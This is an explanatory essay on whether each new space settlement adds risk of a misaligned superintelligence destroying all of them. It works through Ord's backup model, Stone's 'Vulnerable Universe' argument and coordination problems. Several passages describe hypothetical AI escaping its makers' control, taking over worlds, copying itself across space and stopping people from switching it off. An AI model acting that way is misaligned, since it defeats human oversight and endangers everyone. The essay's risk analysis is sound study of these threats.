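# Does each new space settlement add a chance that misaligned AI destroys them all?

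## Why many settlements look safer than one planet

Space settlement means founding communities beyond Earth that can feed, repair and govern themselves. Advocates often argue that it would make humanity safer, because a disaster that ended life on one world would leave the others alive. This is plainly right for an asteroid strike, but less clear for advanced artificial intelligence (AI). An AI system that had escaped its makers' control and overrun one world might go on to the next, and every world that builds such systems risks losing control of them. If both are true, such a loss of control could start on any of a hundred settled worlds and endanger the rest, so settling many worlds could leave humanity less safe than staying on Earth.

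### The basic terms

The philosopher Joseph Gottlieb (2023), in *Should we colonize (interstellar) space?*, defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. An existential risk is a risk of such a catastrophe. Gottlieb counts extinction, a collapse from which civilisation never recovers, and a permanent dystopia, even a painless one. He imagines a society that gradually gives up art, science and learning until later generations don't know what they have lost. An AI takeover that left some people alive but with no further say in their future would also qualify.

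A settlement here means a self-sustaining community off Earth that governs itself, though the formulas also count Earth as one. An outpost that depends on shipments from Earth would die if they stopped, even if the disaster on Earth never reached it. *Security Among The Stars*, an essay from a 2022 summer fellowship of the Swiss Existential Risk Initiative, includes this point among its conditions for a resilient interplanetary civilisation. Nothing close to a self-sustaining settlement exists. Gottlieb, drawing on work by Cannon and Britt, says that building a Martian colony that could feed a million people would take at least a century. Self-government matters because it lets a community decide for itself what AI to build.

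The AI transition is the period in which a society first builds AI more capable than humans and either keeps it aligned, so that it goes on pursuing what its makers intended, or loses control of it. A transition that goes badly produces a misaligned superintelligence, an AI far more capable than humans that pursues goals its makers did not want. Such an AI could be dangerous without hating anyone, because even a goal unrelated to people could give it a use for the energy and materials they live on and a reason to stop them from switching it off.

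### The dispersal argument

The worry about keeping all of humanity on one planet goes back at least to the 1950s, when the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke was putting it to his readers. Not everyone takes it seriously. The Economist mentioned Clarke in a leader on Elon Musk, the founder of the rocket company SpaceX, and called Musk's version of the fear "as misplaced as it is striking". (The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *The goodness of being multi-planetary* is a reply that asks whether the faulty reasoning was Musk's or the newspaper's.)

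Musk is the argument's best-known advocate. His *Making Humans a Multi-Planetary Species* (2017) argues that people will either stay on Earth forever and meet "some eventual extinction event", for which he gives no date, or become a species with more than one planet. SpaceX has since made the same case to investors. Its share prospectus, *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), refers to "species-level redundancy" and to sparing humans the fate of the dinosaurs. Another line from the prospectus, quoted in City AM's *SpaceX IPO prospectus is notably vague on Musk's long-term ambitions*, describes reliance on one planet as "a single point of failure", an engineering term for a part whose breakdown stops the whole machine. The company has in mind a permanent colony on Mars of at least one million people, according to Fortune (2026). By December 2026 Musk was also proposing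 to store copies of human knowledge on the Moon and Mars in case of a new dark age, according to InternetUA's *Ілон Маск хоче створити резервну копію знань людства на Місяці та Марсі* (2026).

Gottlieb lays the reasoning out as an argument with three premises. In slightly simpler words:

1. A catastrophe ends civilisation, or the species, only if it reaches every pocket of humanity.
2. If the pockets are independent of one another, a catastrophe is far less likely to reach all of them.
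3. Settling space would make the pockets independent.
4. So settling space would make it far less likely that a catastrophe reaches everyone.

The arithmetic behind this is short. Let *n* be the number of settlements, Earth included, and let *p* be the chance that any given one fails in a given century. Suppose the failures are statistically independent, meaning that the loss of one settlement tells you nothing about the odds for another. Then the chances multiply, and the chance that all of them fail in the same century is

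*p* × *p* × … × *p* = *p*ⁿ.

With *p* at 10%, the chance of total loss per century is 10% for one planet, 1% for two settlements and 0.1% for three, so each new settlement makes total loss ten times less likely.

The benefit grows over longer periods. Suppose that survivors always refound lost settlements before the next century begins. A single planet with a 10% risk per century has about one chance in 38,000 of lasting 10,000 years, while two settlements have a 37% chance and three have a 90% chance. If there is one settlement in the first century, two in the second, three in the third and so on, the chance of surviving indefinitely is 0.9 × 0.99 × 0.999 × …, or about 89%. Nearly all of the loss comes in the first century, when there is only Earth. Dispersal could therefore give humanity a good chance of surviving indefinitely, rather than merely delay extinction, if the number of independent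 locations kept growing. The philosopher Toby Ord accepts this part of the dispersal argument in *The Precipice* (2020), his book on existential risk.

All of this depends on the settlements being independent, but Gottlieb's premises use a much weaker sense of independence than the formula requires. Gottlieb calls two pockets independent if a catastrophe in one doesn't *necessarily* cause a catastrophe in the other. Two settlements could meet that definition and still fail together nine times out of ten. The formula holds only if the settlements are statistically independent, which distance alone doesn't guarantee.

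Nothing in the formula is specific to space, so sealed shelters on Earth would also count towards *n* if they were independent enough. One reader of *Security Among The Stars* objected that very good shelters would bring most of the same benefit and be far cheaper than settlements. Another replied that people are bad at keeping a bunker sealed when the outside world is so close, and that a single open vent could defeat the purpose without anyone noticing, whereas a settlement in space is forced to stay isolated. This reply has some force for engineered diseases but much less for asteroids, where the case for settlements over shelters has to rest on their size and what they could grow into.

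### Hazards that stay on one world

A local failure is a catastrophe that destroys one settlement and leaves the others intact. Asteroid impacts and supervolcanic eruptions are the clearest examples. Both can kill far from the site, mainly by filling the upper atmosphere with material that blocks sunlight until harvests fail. But the damage spreads through air, so it would not cross the space between Earth and Mars, which was 34.8 million miles at the close approach in 2003 and averages about four times that. An eruption on Earth also doesn't change the odds of a disaster on Mars in the same century, so the failures are statistically independent too.

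Some natural hazards would not strike each settlement independently. A nearby supernova could irradiate every settlement in the solar system at once. Gottlieb expects settlements to be more independent if they spread to other stars than if they stop at the Moon and Mars, but he names a nearby supernova as an exception even then. Asteroid impacts might not stay independent either. The political scientist Daniel Deudney has pointed out that a society able to push an asteroid away from a planet can also push one towards it. Gottlieb answers that defences spread through the solar system would reach more asteroids sooner, so the total risk from impacts could still fall.

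The larger difficulty is that dispersal works best against natural hazards, which are a small part of the problem. Gottlieb cites an estimate by Snyder-Beattie and colleagues that humanity could expect to last another 87,000 years if nature were the only threat, which is roughly a 1 in 870 chance of extinction per century. Ord estimates the chance of an existential catastrophe from all causes in the next hundred years at 1 in 6. That is more than a hundred times higher, and human-made dangers account for the gap, although Ord's figure covers any existential catastrophe and not only extinction.

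### Risks that settlements share

In a December 2026 interview with Tablet magazine, Musk named natural disasters, world war and uncontrolled AI as threats to humanity, according to Kommersant's *Маск назвал угрозы, способные уничтожить человечество* (2026). A second planet offers a very different kind of protection against each.

In *The Precipice*, Ord writes that the dispersal argument applies only to risks that are statistically independent, and many are not. Disease, war, tyranny and the permanent locking-in of bad values are correlated between planets, so if one planet suffers them, the others become somewhat more likely to suffer them too. He describes two other risks as almost completely correlated. One is vacuum collapse, a hypothetical event in which empty space drops into a lower energy state and the change spreads at close to the speed of light, destroying everything in its path.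 The other is unaligned artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities or better that doesn't share human aims. Ord says of such risks that "if they affect one planet, they will likely affect all".

Ord's "only" is a little too strong, because correlation comes in degrees. The chance that two settlements both fail is the chance that one fails, multiplied by the chance that the other fails *given that the first has*. If each has a 10% risk and the risks are independent, the chance of losing both is 1%. If the fall of one raises the other's risk to 50%, the chance of losing both is 5%, so adding the second settlement still halves the risk of losing everything. War and disease may well fall somewhere between these two cases. (Mariner 7, a NASA probe, took 128 days to reach Mars in 1969, and on a voyage of that length most infections would become apparent before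 the ship arrived.) If the fall of one raises the other's risk to 95%, which is one way to read "almost completely correlated", the chance of losing both is 9.5%, barely below the 10% risk with a single settlement.

AI sits at that end of the range because an AI able to defeat one technological civilisation could presumably build spacecraft, or send copies of itself by radio to any computer that would accept them, whereas dust and lava cannot leave a planet. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, made this point to Musk in the canteen of the SpaceX factory. In a Vanity Fair profile that FA Magazine reprinted, Musk says that humanity needs Mars as a bolt-hole in case AI turns against it, and Hassabis, amused, replies that the AI would simply follow people there. In a 2023 TIME article, *The Control Key*, Musk instead justifies Mars by the danger of world war, an asteroid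 strike or the collapse of civilisation, and Hassabis adds AI to the list. Ord's passage states the correlation without arguing for it, and some people disagree, including the astronomer Michael Garrett, who sees dispersal as a protection against AI as well.

Suppose Ord is right. The table adds to the earlier arithmetic a 1% chance per century that a single shared hazard strikes every settlement at once. The numbers are only illustrative.

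| Settlements | Chance of losing all, separate failures only | Chance of losing all, with the shared hazard added |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10.9% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.99% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.1% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 1.01% |

The total risk falls quickly at first, then levels off just above 1%, however many settlements are added. Gottlieb describes settlement as a way of removing the uncorrelated portion of the total risk. The remainder doesn't trouble him, because he thinks nobody ever expected space settlement to deal with every existential risk. *Security Among The Stars* likewise lists rogue AI among the hazards that settlement doesn't affect. If this account is complete, settlement still improves safety, because it reduces the other risks without increasing the risk from AI.

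Correlation alone can show that settlements do not help against AI, but not that they make the danger worse. If two settlements each have a 10% chance of failing, all causes included, the chance of losing both can never exceed 10%, however correlated the failures are. A second settlement does harm only if its existence raises Earth's own chance of failing. An asteroid hitting Mars can't do that, but a catastrophe that starts in one settlement and goes on to destroy or take over all of them can. *Security Among The Stars* treats preventing such knock-on effects as extremely important, though it is about disasters in general rather than AI.

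Ord's sentence about AI is conditional: it describes what follows if unaligned AI has affected one planet, not how often that will happen. While only Earth builds advanced AI, the disaster can begin in only one place. If Mars went through its own AI transition, the disaster could begin in two places, and people on Earth who had managed their transition safely would also depend on how people on Mars managed theirs. Ord doesn't draw this consequence in the book, but he has since sketched a numerical model in which additional planets eventually raise the total risk. The 1% in the last column of the table would then grow with every settlement instead of being a fixed floor, and past some number of worlds this growth could outweigh the safety gained from having backups. This stronger claim, that more settlements mean more danger from AI, is the one that would count against settling space at all.

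## The argument that every settlement adds a chance of losing them all

The argument that more settlements mean more danger from AI needs five premises. People who make it usually leave one or two of them unsaid, but in full it runs:

1. Each settlement goes through its own AI transition.
2. Each transition has some chance of producing a misaligned superintelligence.
3. A misaligned superintelligence in one settlement can reach the others.
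4. The others can't stop it.
5. No authority prevents anyone from building it.
6. So each new settlement adds a chance of losing them all.

The dispersal argument is reassuring because every settlement has to fail before humanity is gone. Under these premises every settlement has to succeed. Let *m* be the chance that one settlement's AI transition produces a misaligned superintelligence, and suppose for now that the transitions are independent. The chance that all *n* of them go well is (1 − *m*)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one goes badly is

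1 − (1 − *m*)ⁿ.

With *m* at 1%, that comes to 1% for Earth alone, 9.6% for ten settlements, 63% for a hundred and more than 99.99% for a thousand.

The conclusion needs all five premises. If Mars imports AI that people on Earth have already made safe, Mars has no transition of its own and adds no risk. If a misaligned AI can't cross space, or loses the fight when it arrives, it destroys only the world that built it. Extra settlements then protect humanity just as they do against asteroids. An authority able to stop every dangerous project would bring *m* close to zero everywhere.

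The premises can also be partly true. Let *s* be the chance that a misaligned superintelligence, once it exists, takes any particular other settlement. Each new settlement then adds roughly *m* × *s* to the risk to each of the others, or half a percentage point if *m* is 1% and *s* is 50%.

### Where the argument came from

An early version of this argument comes from a discussion of Musk's plans for Mars that opened on the web forum LessWrong in November 2012. One reader imagined that cheap spaceflight arrives first and AI only centuries later. Despite the settlers' long head start, an AI would catch up with them however far from Earth they had gone, because it could survive harder acceleration than a human body can, travel faster, and multiply more quickly before sending out its next ships. The reader added that more settlements make it more likely that someone, somewhere builds such an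 AI. Settling space could therefore raise existential risk.

In 2015, the science-fiction writer Charles Stross approached the problem through the Great Filter, a name for whatever stops intelligent life from spreading between the stars, and a possible reason why nobody has seen any aliens. The journalist George Dvorsky had published a list of ways to wreck the solar system. Anders Sandberg, who studies existential risk, had replied that they were poor candidates for the filter because a civilisation advanced enough to cause most of them would probably have reached other stars already.

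Stross proposed a farther-reaching disaster that starts with a von Neumann probe, an automated spacecraft that can refuel, repair and copy itself. According to The Week's *Destroy all life in the galaxy with this one weird trick*, the probe flies to a suitable star and turns the planets there into a swarm of solar-powered computers. The swarm searches nearby stars for oxygen, radio signals and other signs of life, and attacks when it finds them. Stross's weapon was a laser powered by the output of a whole star. He called the senders "griefers", gamers' slang for people who play to spoil the game for others, and argued that one such civilisation would be enough to destroy life throughout the galaxy. *The Great Filter*, a blog post from April 2015, called the machinery "way over the top".

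Stross's griefers are aliens who act on purpose, and his scenario doesn't depend on how many worlds humans settle. Jordan Stone linked the risk to the number of settlements in April 2024, in a comment on *Space settlement and the time of perils*, an essay about whether spreading into space would do much to prevent extinction. Stone thought it entirely possible that each additional planet makes the end of all life more likely. He assumed that destruction will always be easier than defence at the limits of technology, that one culprit is enough to destroy everyone, and that nobody could govern colonies whose messages to one another might take thousands of years. He gave four examples of a weapon or accident that could end all life, including an unaligned superintelligence, and only one of the four had to be possible for his argument to work.

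### Stone's longer case

In June 2025 Stone, then a PhD student, expanded the comment into an essay, *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*. The essay focuses on what Stone calls galactic existential risks, events that could destroy the prospects of a spacefaring civilisation of any size. He lists ten kinds, including superintelligence, self-replicating machines and vacuum decay. He excludes disasters that he thinks would stay on one planet, such as nuclear war, and those that a civilisation can outgrow by spreading further, such as exploding stars.

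Stone accepts that dispersal helps, but argues that growth brings danger as well as protection. In his account, scattered worlds are harder to destroy together but also harder to govern, a larger population has more survivors and more potential culprits, and access to more energy allows stronger defences and stronger weapons. He concludes that the danger outweighs the protection because even if each star system adds only a tiny chance of losing every settlement, the loss becomes almost a certainty over enough systems and enough time.

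Stone argues that an aligned superintelligence elsewhere in the galaxy might not protect against a misaligned one. He compares the threat to nuclear weapons, which could destroy any country within an hour, even though countries took thousands of years to build. A hostile AI that didn't care about its own survival would be even harder to deter or contain. But countries are about half an hour apart by missile, and it's far from obvious that the comparison holds for worlds that are years apart even at the speed of light.

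Stone puts the chance that superintelligence is possible at 100%, and the chance that it could end a galactic civilisation at 80%. For self-replicating machines, he gives 100% and 75%. He presents these as best guesses and doesn't derive them from a model. The 80% applies only if someone creates a dangerous superintelligence. It doesn't measure *m*, how often a settlement would create one, so someone could accept both of his figures for superintelligence and still think that almost every AI transition will go well.

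These guesses also don't support near-certainty. The missing 20% stands for the possibility that even a superintelligence couldn't destroy a civilisation spread over a galaxy. If physics and distance determine whether it could, the answer is the same for every settlement, and founding a thousand more wouldn't change it. On Stone's own numbers, extra settlements could then push the chance of ruin from this source towards 80% but never past it, because only the part of the risk that varies from world to world accumulates.

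A settlement might run a small risk of triggering vacuum decay in every century it exists, whereas an AI transition is more like a one-time risk for each settlement. If the transition ends with aligned AI firmly in charge, that settlement may never face the risk again. Stone suspects that the danger never goes away, because someone could still build a hostile system after others have learned to build safe ones. If he's right, the risk grows with time as well as with the number of settlements. The basic argument doesn't depend on this, since new settlements bring new transitions.

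The blogger Bentham's Bulldog gave the argument its current name, the "Vulnerable Universe hypothesis", in early 2026. The name recalls the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis", which holds that some level of technology will by default devastate any civilisation that hasn't developed much stronger policing and global governance than ours. Jordan Stone adopted the name in *What to do in a vulnerable universe* (2026), which also quotes a response from Toby Ord. Ord wrote that settling more star systems "creates more and more opportunities" for disasters that could destroy them all. He calculated that with 100 billion settled systems, civilisation would go through 100 billion centuries' worth of the risk every century. He applied this at least to dangers with no possible defence, such as vacuum collapse, which leaves open whether it applies to AI.

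Stone is less sure in the sequel, where he puts the chance that galactic risks are real and able to destroy a galactic civilisation at anywhere from 20% to 70%, "depending on the day". He no longer counts superintelligence among his main worries in its own right, and mentions it only as something that might steer a self-replicating spacecraft. He also now expects physics to favour the defender in conflicts between star systems, having assumed the opposite a year earlier. These changes weaken the AI version of the argument, which assumes that the attacker wins, but barely affect the version based on vacuum decay, which nobody could fight off.

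Stone also argues that the whole threat depends on the actors being powerful, numerous and divergent, meaning that they act independently and may come to want different things. The danger shrinks if any one of these features is missing. He considers a lack of divergence one of the strongest objections to his view, because advanced civilisations might all reach the same moral conclusions, and none would then choose to do something that could destroy everyone.

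That objection works best against deliberate destruction, which is Stone's main concern. He thinks the most likely motive is a wish to end suffering on an enormous scale. But settlements that agree about everything that matters could still each lose control of an AI by mistake. Ord also notes that even if every settlement is well-meaning and cooperative, part of the risk of accidents multiplies with their number. Shared values would help with AI mainly by making every settlement equally cautious, and even a very cautious settlement can make mistakes.

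### Weakest links and lone decisions

In 1983 Jack Hirshleifer described a low-lying island where each resident builds the stretch of sea wall along their own land. The sea comes in wherever the wall is lowest, so one careless resident can undo everyone else's work. Economists call flood protection on this island a weakest-link good, because the lowest stretch sets the protection that everyone gets. Hirshleifer contrasted it with a best-shot good, for which only the best effort counts, as when several batteries fire at one incoming missile and a single hit is enough.

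Space settlement looks like a best-shot good in the dispersal argument, because humanity survives an asteroid or a plague as long as its safest settlement does. It looks like a weakest-link good in the argument from AI, because if a misaligned AI can spread, humanity survives only if even its least safe settlement avoids building one. With more settlements, the safest is likely to be safer and the least safe is likely to be less safe. Suppose each settlement's level of care is a random number between 0 and 100. With one settlement, the expected level is 50. With nine, the highest and lowest levels are on average 90 and 10. With 99, they are 99 and 1.

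Hirshleifer found that underprovision is much less serious for weakest-link goods than for most public goods, to which people contribute too little because they can rely on others to make up the difference. On the island nobody can, since a neighbour's higher wall doesn't keep the sea out of your stretch. By the same reasoning, settlements should have a strong interest in making their own AI safe. But a landowner who is too poor to build, or doesn't believe in the flood, still leaves a gap. A young settlement short of labour might similarly lack the means to make its AI safe, and whether it believes AI is dangerous may depend on who founded it.

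If each settlement adds its own chance of disaster, the least safe one doesn't determine the whole risk. Suppose one settlement has a 10% chance of producing a misaligned superintelligence and nine others have a 0.1% chance each. The chance that at least one of the ten does so is 10.8%, nearly all of it from the reckless one. If the other nine decide that their caution is pointless and let their own risk rise to 1% each, the total rises to 17.8%. Their caution therefore still reduces the total risk, though it can't bring it below the 10% from the least safe settlement.

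The number of settlements matters even when none is more reckless than the rest. Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Sandberg described the reason in 2016 and called it the unilateralist's curse. It arises when several people all want a good outcome and each can take some action alone. Each has to judge whether the action would do more good than harm, and their judgements contain errors. If they all act on their own judgement, the action happens as soon as the most optimistic of them thinks it worthwhile. In a larger group, the most optimistic member is likely to be more optimistic.

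Suppose switching on a certain AI would be a mistake, and each settlement has a 16% chance of wrongly concluding that it's safe (the chance of an error of more than one standard deviation in the wrong direction). With five settlements, the chance that at least one makes the mistake is 58%, and with twenty it's 97%. *Destroying the universe* uses similar reasoning about vacuum decay. It warns against leaving space colonisation entirely unregulated, because any sufficiently advanced civilisation might be able to destroy most of the future's value on its own.

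The calculation assumes that the settlements make their errors independently. If all twenty relied on the same flawed safety test, they would all reach the same verdict, and the chance of a mistake would stay at 16%. People who know about the curse can also correct for it. A settlement might take it as a warning that nineteen others could have switched the system on and didn't. This works well enough on one planet, where news travels in seconds. But the star nearest to the Sun is more than four light years away, so a settlement there would only know what settlements near the Sun had decided more than four years earlier.

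### More people or more governments

Not everyone in the 2012 discussion accepted that places should count at all. Another reader replied that the chance of someone building AI depends on how many people are working on it, and that it makes no difference how many locations they work in. This is a good objection. If a thousand AI researchers move from Earth to Mars and carry on exactly as before, there are no more projects than there were, and if each project is as risky as it used to be, the total risk hasn't changed. (The same reader did allow that harsh surroundings might speed up technology, as war does, and mentioned a Frank Herbert novel in which a ship's crew has to create an AI to survive the voyage.)

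One answer is that more worlds will eventually hold more people, some of whom will build AI. The reader who started the argument agreed, but population growth takes a long time. A small settlement on Mars would add almost nothing to the billions already on Earth, and another participant doubted that it would raise the total population at all within the period that matters.

The better answer is that spreading out makes coordination harder. A single community on Earth has some hope of agreeing to hold back a new AI until people are confident that it's safe, and of policing those who won't wait. Groups separated by long journeys, with no shared police force, would find both much harder. They might also compete, each hurrying to get its own supposedly safe AI running before a dangerous one arrives from somewhere else, which would raise *m* for everyone. If one settlement alone has a 5% risk,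 two that keep to the same standard have a 9.8% chance of at least one failure. If rivalry raises each settlement's risk to 8%, that chance rises to 15.4%. So the researchers who moved to Mars could increase the danger even if nobody else joined them.

Ord distinguishes more sharply between adding people and adding governments. He suspects that doubling the population of a well-governed star system wouldn't double its chance of causing a galactic disaster, because a good government can restrain its most irresponsible citizens. Doubling the number of independently governed systems might double the chance, because any one of their governments could decide that avoiding the risk isn't a priority, and there would be no higher authority to restrain it.

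A simple model shows how this answers the objection about places. Suppose each government has a 5% chance of failing to control AI at all, and that where control fails, each project has a 10% chance of producing a misaligned superintelligence. Ten projects under one government give a total risk of 3.3%. Twenty projects under the same government raise it to 4.4%, and adding more can never raise it above 5%. But if the twenty projects are split evenly between two independent governments, the risk is 6.4%. This increase comes entirely from the division, since the number of people and projects is the same.

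The result depends on governments controlling AI most of the time. If they rarely do, the risk depends on the number of projects, and the critic of 2012 is right. The result also depends on what counts as a government. A Martian town adds no new decision-maker if its AI laboratories answer to regulators on Earth, but a Mars divided among five rival city-states might add five.

Earth has nearly two hundred governments, so treating it as one settlement overstates the relative increase in risk from the first space settlement. Suppose five states on Earth can each permit dangerous AI without anyone overruling them, and each has a 5% chance of disaster. The risk is already 22.6%, and an independent Mars with the same 5% chance would raise it by about a sixth, to 26.5%. If Earth acted as one, Mars would nearly double the risk, from 5% to 9.8%. Mars adds four or five percentage points in both cases.

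## How the gain from backups compares with the added risk

An independent Mars might add four or five percentage points to the risk from AI, but it would also be a backup for Earth, and that benefit could outweigh the added risk. In a June 2025 comment on *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, Ord proposed a simple way to compare the two effects. He supposes that each planet has a fixed chance per century, *p*, of a catastrophe that destroys civilisation on that planet alone, and a fixed chance, *q*, of starting a spreading failure, which destroys civilisation on every planet. Unless everyone dies in the same century, the survivors resettle the planets that failed.

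### Ord's model

With *n* planets, the risk of losing everything in a given century is roughly

*p*ⁿ + *nq*.

The term *p*ⁿ is the chance that all the planets fail separately, as in the dispersal argument. The term *nq* is approximately the chance that at least one of them starts a spreading failure. Each new planet makes *p*ⁿ smaller and *nq* larger.

Ord sets *p* at 10% and *q* at one in a million. He gives the totals for one, two and a million planets and says the total is lowest at about six. The other figures in the table follow from the formula.

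| Planets | All fail separately | One starts a spreading failure | Total risk per century |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1 in a million | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 2 in a million | 1% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 3 in a million | 0.1% |
| 6 | 1 in a million | 6 in a million | 7 in a million |
| 7 | 0.1 in a million | 7 in a million | 7.1 in a million |
| 1,000,000 | practically zero | 63% | 63% |

Going from five planets to six removes nine chances in a million of separate failure and adds one chance in a million of a spreading one. The seventh planet removes only 0.9 in a million and still adds one, so it does slightly more harm than good. (At a million planets *nq* would come to 100%, which is too high, because several planets could start a spreading failure in the same century. The exact expression, 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ, gives 63%.)

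On these numbers, the risk is lowest with six planets and rises very slowly after that. A civilisation of 10,000 planets would face a risk of about 1% per century, the same as a civilisation of two and about a tenth of what Earth faces alone. The risk would return to Earth's 10% only at about 105,000 planets.

Ord calls the model overly simple and his numbers arbitrary. One in a million isn't his estimate for AI, and anyone who expects AI transitions to go wrong fairly often would use a much larger *q*.

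The model also depends on four assumptions that may not hold for AI. Ord treats the planets as independent, although planets that ran copies of the same AI would tend to succeed or fail together. He keeps *p* and *q* constant, so in the model a planet that has managed AI safely for a thousand years is as dangerous as a new one. He also assumes that every failure that spreads reaches every planet, and that the planets have no defence against it. Lukas Finnveden, who replied to the same essay, puts the chance that attackers would have the advantage in space below 50%.

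### The safest number of settlements

Ord stops at his example, but his model implies a formula for the safest number at any *p* and *q*. Treat *n* as a quantity that can vary smoothly. As it grows, *p*ⁿ falls at the rate *p*ⁿ × ln(1/*p*), where ln is the natural logarithm, while *nq* rises at the rate *q*. The total is lowest where these rates are equal:

*p*ⁿ × ln(1/*p*) = *q*.

Solving for *n* gives

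*n* = ln(ln(1/*p*) / *q*) / ln(1/*p*).

For Ord's numbers this comes to 6.4, and comparing six and seven shows that six is best. In the next table, *p* stays at 10% and *q* increases.

| *q* per century | Formula gives | Safest number | Total risk at that number | Largest number still safer than Earth alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 6.4 | 6 | 0.0007% | about 105,000 |
| 0.1% | 3.4 | 3 | 0.4% | 106 |
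| 1% | 2.4 | 2 | 3% | 11 |
| 10% | 1.4 | 1 | 19% | none |

Each tenfold rise in *q* lowers the best number of settlements by one, because when *p* is 10%, each extra settlement makes it ten times less likely that they all fail separately. The last column shows how many settlements humanity can have before it would have been better off staying on Earth. That limit falls much faster, from a hundred thousand when *q* is one in a million to eleven when *q* is 1%.

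The safest number of worlds also depends on how likely each one is to fail from local causes. When *q* is one in a million, the safest number is 19 if each world has a 50% chance of local failure per century, and three if each has a 1% chance.

These numbers are small because the risk from local failures falls quickly with each added backup. Ord notes that if humanity faced only local failures, the number of backups would need to grow only logarithmically with time to give it some chance of surviving forever. One extra settlement would be enough each time the age of civilisation multiplied by a fixed factor smaller than 1/*p* (ten when *p* is 10%). *Indefinite survival through backup copies* (Sandberg and Armstrong, 2012) proved this logarithmic result for copies of anything, provided the copies fail independently and survivors can replace lost ones quickly.

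Suppose the factor is five. Humanity starts with Earth and, counting from the start, adds a second settlement after 4 centuries, a third after 24, a fourth after 124 and so on. After a billion years it would need only eleven settlements, and its chance of never dying out would be about 44%.

Having more settlements means more disasters in total, but that doesn't matter much. *Colonization and Collapse* (2015) compares a population in one big colony with a population spread over many small colonies that collapse independently. With *n* colonies there are *n* times as many collapses, yet the scattered population survives more easily because each collapse affects only one colony.

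Sandberg and Armstrong write that as copies are added, risks that affect every copy eventually outweigh the tiny chance that all the copies fail separately, and that beyond this point more copies bring no further advantage. In Ord's model, adding copies does harm, because each one can start a disaster that hits them all.

Electrical engineers have met the same problem in relays, which are switches operated by another circuit. A designer can connect several contacts side by side so that current still flows if one sticks open. But if one sticks closed, current keeps flowing whatever the others do. Wu, Yao and Wang's *Optimization design on reliability of three-state electrical redundant system* gives the reliability of *n* contacts as the chance that none sticks closed minus the chance that all stick open. Its formula for the best *n* reduces to the one above when the chance of sticking closed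 is small.

In their worked example, three contacts have a calculated reliability of 99.999% over a year if the conventional method is used, which ignores contacts sticking closed. When both faults are included, three contacts are 98.86% reliable and two are 99.24%, so adding the third makes the circuit less reliable. Engineers have long understood this. Gell, Okuno and Shinofuji (1976) already credit Barlow, Hunter and Proschan with finding the optimum number of units. However, a manufacturer can measure how often contacts stick, and nobody has comparable data for planets.

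### When a second world is worth having

If Mars were a second planet like Earth, it would lower the chance of separate failure from *p* to *p*² and add *q*, so it would make humanity safer as long as *p*(1 − *p*) is larger than *q*. With *p* at 10%, Mars helps at any *q* below about 9%. If Earth and Mars each had a 5% chance per century of starting a spreading failure, Mars would lower the total risk from 14.5% to 10.7%.

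The trade-off is much worse for a fragile settlement. Suppose Mars has the same 5% chance of building an AI that destroys everyone, but also has a 90% chance per century of collapsing on its own. It would rarely survive to serve as a backup, and it would raise the total risk to 17.9%. Young settlements are likely to be fragile, so a colony's first decades could be the worst time for it to have its own AI programme.

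The result also depends on which disasters count towards *p*. Natural hazards alone probably have less than a 1 in 870 chance per century of ending humanity. If *p* covers only these hazards, settling Mars would do more harm than good at any *q* above about 0.1%, and perhaps at much lower values. The case for a second world is therefore stronger if wars, engineered plagues and other human-made disasters can stay on one planet.

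*Retaining Earth's Habitability Beyond the Life of the Sun* (2026) reaches a harsher conclusion without using numbers. It is mainly a plan for keeping Earth warm with an artificial sun, but it also considers moving to other stars. Settlers might diverge from those who stay in beliefs and technology, then return after a few million years and wipe them out. This danger grows with time and with the number of separate groups. The paper accepts that scattering protects against astronomical disasters, but argues that it creates a greater danger, because those disasters are predictable and the development of civilisations isn't. It concludes that a civilisation that has to move should move all at once.

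Predictability does lower *p*, since people who see a disaster coming can prepare for it, but an unpredictable danger can still be very unlikely. The paper also weighs scattering only against astronomical disasters and leaves out the human-made local failures that account for most of the 10% in Ord's example.

Jordan Stone discussed Ord's optimum in February 2026 and described a "sweet spot" with enough independent colonies to survive local disasters but few enough to coordinate or monitor. He thinks the number depends on whether defenders have the advantage, how quickly the colonies' values drift apart, and which dangers turn out to be real. He also thinks people would have to keep revising it.

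Stone's mention of monitoring suggests a change to Ord's model. If a larger civilisation is harder to coordinate, *q* should rise with *n*. If each settlement's chance of starting a spreading failure were one in a million multiplied by the number of settlements, the safest number would drop only from six to five, but the risk at that number would be 35 in a million instead of seven. A thousand settlements would then bring the risk to 63% per century, compared with a million settlements under Ord's original numbers.

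### The AI transition as a single event

A constant *q* suits a danger that recurs every century, so Ord's model doesn't cover an AI transition that each settlement goes through only once. If each transition carries a risk *m*, the chance that all *n* settlements survive is (1 − *m*)ⁿ, as before. With *m* at 10%, Earth alone has a 90% chance of surviving. The chance that all survive is 35% for ten settlements and about one in 38,000 for a hundred.

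A 10% risk is plausible for Earth. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gives a 10% chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2100 if AI advances rapidly by 2030. That forecast covers any such catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the people alive, including disasters far short of extinction and some in which nobody loses control of an AI. It is also a forecast for the first civilisation to develop advanced AI, and later settlements could learn from Earth's experience.

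The formula also shows how safe each transition would have to be. For a 90% chance that everyone survives, *m* can be at most about 0.105 divided by the number of settlements. That is roughly 1% for ten settlements, 0.1% for a hundred, and one in a trillion for the 100 billion star systems in Ord's larger example.

Ord makes a similar calculation for risks that recur. He thinks it might not be very hard to get the risk down to 1% per century within a few centuries. But for a civilisation of 100 billion systems to stay at that level, each system's risk would have to be 0.00000000001% per century, and he is less sure that anyone could achieve this. He adds that the actual chance of disaster has to be this low, but people don't need to be that confident that it is. If an AI design really can't fail, it meets the standard even if the best engineers are only 99% sure of it. All the settlements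 would share the remaining doubt, so it wouldn't grow with their number.

If we treat the transition as a single event, having a hundred settlements looks terrible, but the first few look better. This is because each settlement adds *m* to the danger only once but serves as a backup in every century afterwards.

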